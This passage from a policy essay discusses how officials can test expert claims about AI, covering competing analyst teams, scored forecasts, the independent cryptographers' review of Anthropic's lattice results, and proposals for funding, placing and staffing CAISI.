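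A competing team creates disagreement on purpose. Team B did this badly, because the organisers chose its members for their views and nobody neutral weighed the result. A better example comes from 2011, when the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled house in Pakistan. Analysts who had not worked on the case studied the same intelligence and looked for other explanations. The CIA's lead analyst was about 95 per cent sure that bin Laden was there, while the new team's lowest estimate was about 40 per cent. Bin Laden was there, but President Obama had treated the odds as roughly even when he ordered the raid.

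Competing teams seem to help most when the question is narrow, both teams see the same evidence, and the person who receives their work favours neither team. They help less when a disagreement rests on general beliefs about the world. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend weeks considering each other's arguments. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe threatening humanity's survival this century at about 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1 per cent. An official could at least use such an exercise to learn which assumptions divide the two sides.

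### Scored forecasts

Forecasters can also build up a record that officials can check. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives ten events a 90 per cent chance each and six of them happen. The expert scores 0.33. Saying 60 per cent every time would have scored 0.24, and even saying 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25.

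From 2011 to 2015 the intelligence research organisation IARPA ran a forecasting tournament on world affairs. The best amateurs, known as superforecasters, stayed accurate year after year, which is hard to explain by luck. But a good record on elections and border disputes may not carry over to AI. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

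Scoring also works badly for the most important claims. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, and a forecast of a policy's effects can't be scored if the government doesn't adopt it. Officials can instead ask for short-term forecasts that follow from the same reasoning, such as how well models will do on a particular test next year.

### How cryptographers checked Anthropic's findings

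On 16 November 2026 Anthropic sent the US government and several independent cryptographers drafts of four papers on results that unreleased Claude models had found. The papers were about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard to solve that engineers use them to protect data. Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient but could also give attackers a shortcut.

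One paper described such a shortcut for a future quantum computer. Its advantage over older attacks appears as each structured block of the lattice grows. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group explained that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the blocks at a fixed size and gain security by adding more of them. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations. Older attacks need far fewer and are already impractical. The other three papers strengthened the case for using lattices without the extra structure.

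The group published its assessment on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers and two weeks after the drafts went out. It expected researchers to improve the attack but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended using the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST (2026), which is responsible for the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

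The group did this well with little institutional backing. An Anthropic employee announced the group but said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. One of its 21 members, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, had helped design both standards, so he had a professional interest in their survival. This mattered less than it would have in a secret review, because any cryptographer could read the papers and object.

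Anthropic had also written its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the panel could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a verified proof doesn't settle that question. One drawback of the process, according to Knodel, was that news of the panel fed rumours that AI had broken the internet's encryption.

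In another case that week, outsiders could check almost nothing. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Neither the agencies nor the companies identified the systems. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had to work from the wording of the National Security Agency's advice. He inferred that the widely used family of 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, since, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

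The agencies had reason to be cautious because publishing the details might have helped attackers. But a panel like JASON could have examined the secret results and published a conclusion without revealing the method. Forecasts about future AI are harder to check, for a reason other than secrecy.

| | Anthropic's lattice results | The undisclosed discoveries | A forecast that AI will soon automate AI research |
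|---|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders examine? | Papers and machine-checked proofs | A few general statements | The forecaster's data and assumptions |
| How do experts measure the danger? | By the operations an attack would need | Probably the same way, but nobody has published a figure | They have no agreed measure |
| How mature is the field? | Decades of public attempts to break codes | The same | A few years of tests on fast-changing models |
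| When can someone settle it? | Within weeks, for today's standards | Once the details come out | Mostly by waiting to see what happens |

An expert panel could still find mistakes in the reasoning behind a forecast, but it could not give an official the kind of answer the cryptographers gave in two weeks.

### Proposals for CAISI

CAISI could provide such reviews for frontier AI if it had more money and freedom. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the office into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice what Congress gave the office in 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't yet know what the work would cost.

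A law establishing CAISI would make it harder for a president to abolish the office. It would not guarantee funding, because Congress votes on that separately. The law that created OTA is still in force, but Congress has not funded OTA since 1995. A law also would not stop officials from removing CAISI's director or silencing its staff unless it prohibited those actions. Requiring CAISI to publish its results within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed, might protect its independence more than a bigger budget would.

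*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a more ambitious and expensive office with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. Its director could warn the president directly, and GAO would review its work after three years. The budget would be large for CAISI but small for a defence programme, and the upper annual figure is less than the Pentagon offered any single AI company in 2025.

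#### Where the office should sit

The June bill would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, its parent agency within the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defence departments, because Commerce's duty to promote business could conflict with testing AI for dangers. Energy already has secure computers and nuclear expertise.

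The NSA may have a larger role already. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and has sometimes delayed their release. VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, then withdrew it in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a back door. The NSA could keep running secret tests, but an office that publishes its findings should probably be outside the agency.

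#### Licensing independent auditors

A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also block many state AI laws for three years, which lost it most Democrats' support. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

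Licensing won't make auditors honest if the companies they audit choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less. Auditing an AI model is much harder than measuring emissions, but CAISI could assign and pay auditors in the same way.

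#### Cost, speed, leaks and staff

The government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to act on the Fable jailbreak. In a real emergency, officials may have to decide before any panel can meet, but they could make their order expire after two weeks unless independent experts had reviewed the evidence by then. The cryptographers needed about two weeks for their review, though they had unusually good material to work with.

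Each additional reviewer is also another person who could leak or lose a secret. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a government computer that held several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The FAS memo estimates that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for these tests, but recommends putting them in a facility secure enough to resist another state. The memo concludes that if the government can't build one in time, CAISI shouldn't hold the weights. Evaluators could then work on the company's premises, though this would make them somewhat less independent.

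The shortage of experts without ties to industry may be the hardest problem. The government could still use people who have worked for a frontier laboratory if it made them publish their financial interests, kept them off decisions about recent employers, and had people from other fields review their methods. Government salaries closer to what companies pay would also help. The June bill, however, would cap the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too.

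### Questions to ask before acting on an expert's claim

An official with a day to decide can't set up a panel, but can still ask the expert, and someone who disagrees with the expert, these questions:

- What exactly do you expect to happen, by when, and how likely is it?
- Which part of this did somebody measure, and which part is a judgment about how people or governments will behave?
- Has anyone outside your organisation repeated the test, and did the conditions resemble real use?
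- What could we learn in the next few months that would change your mind?
- What did you predict about this subject two years ago, and what happened?
- Who pays you, and who would gain from the policy you recommend?
- Who is the best-informed person who disagrees with you, and may I speak to them without you in the room?
- If the evidence is secret, which independent experts have seen all of it?
- What would it cost us to act if you are wrong, or to wait if you are right?
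- How could we reverse the decision, and on what date will we look at it again?
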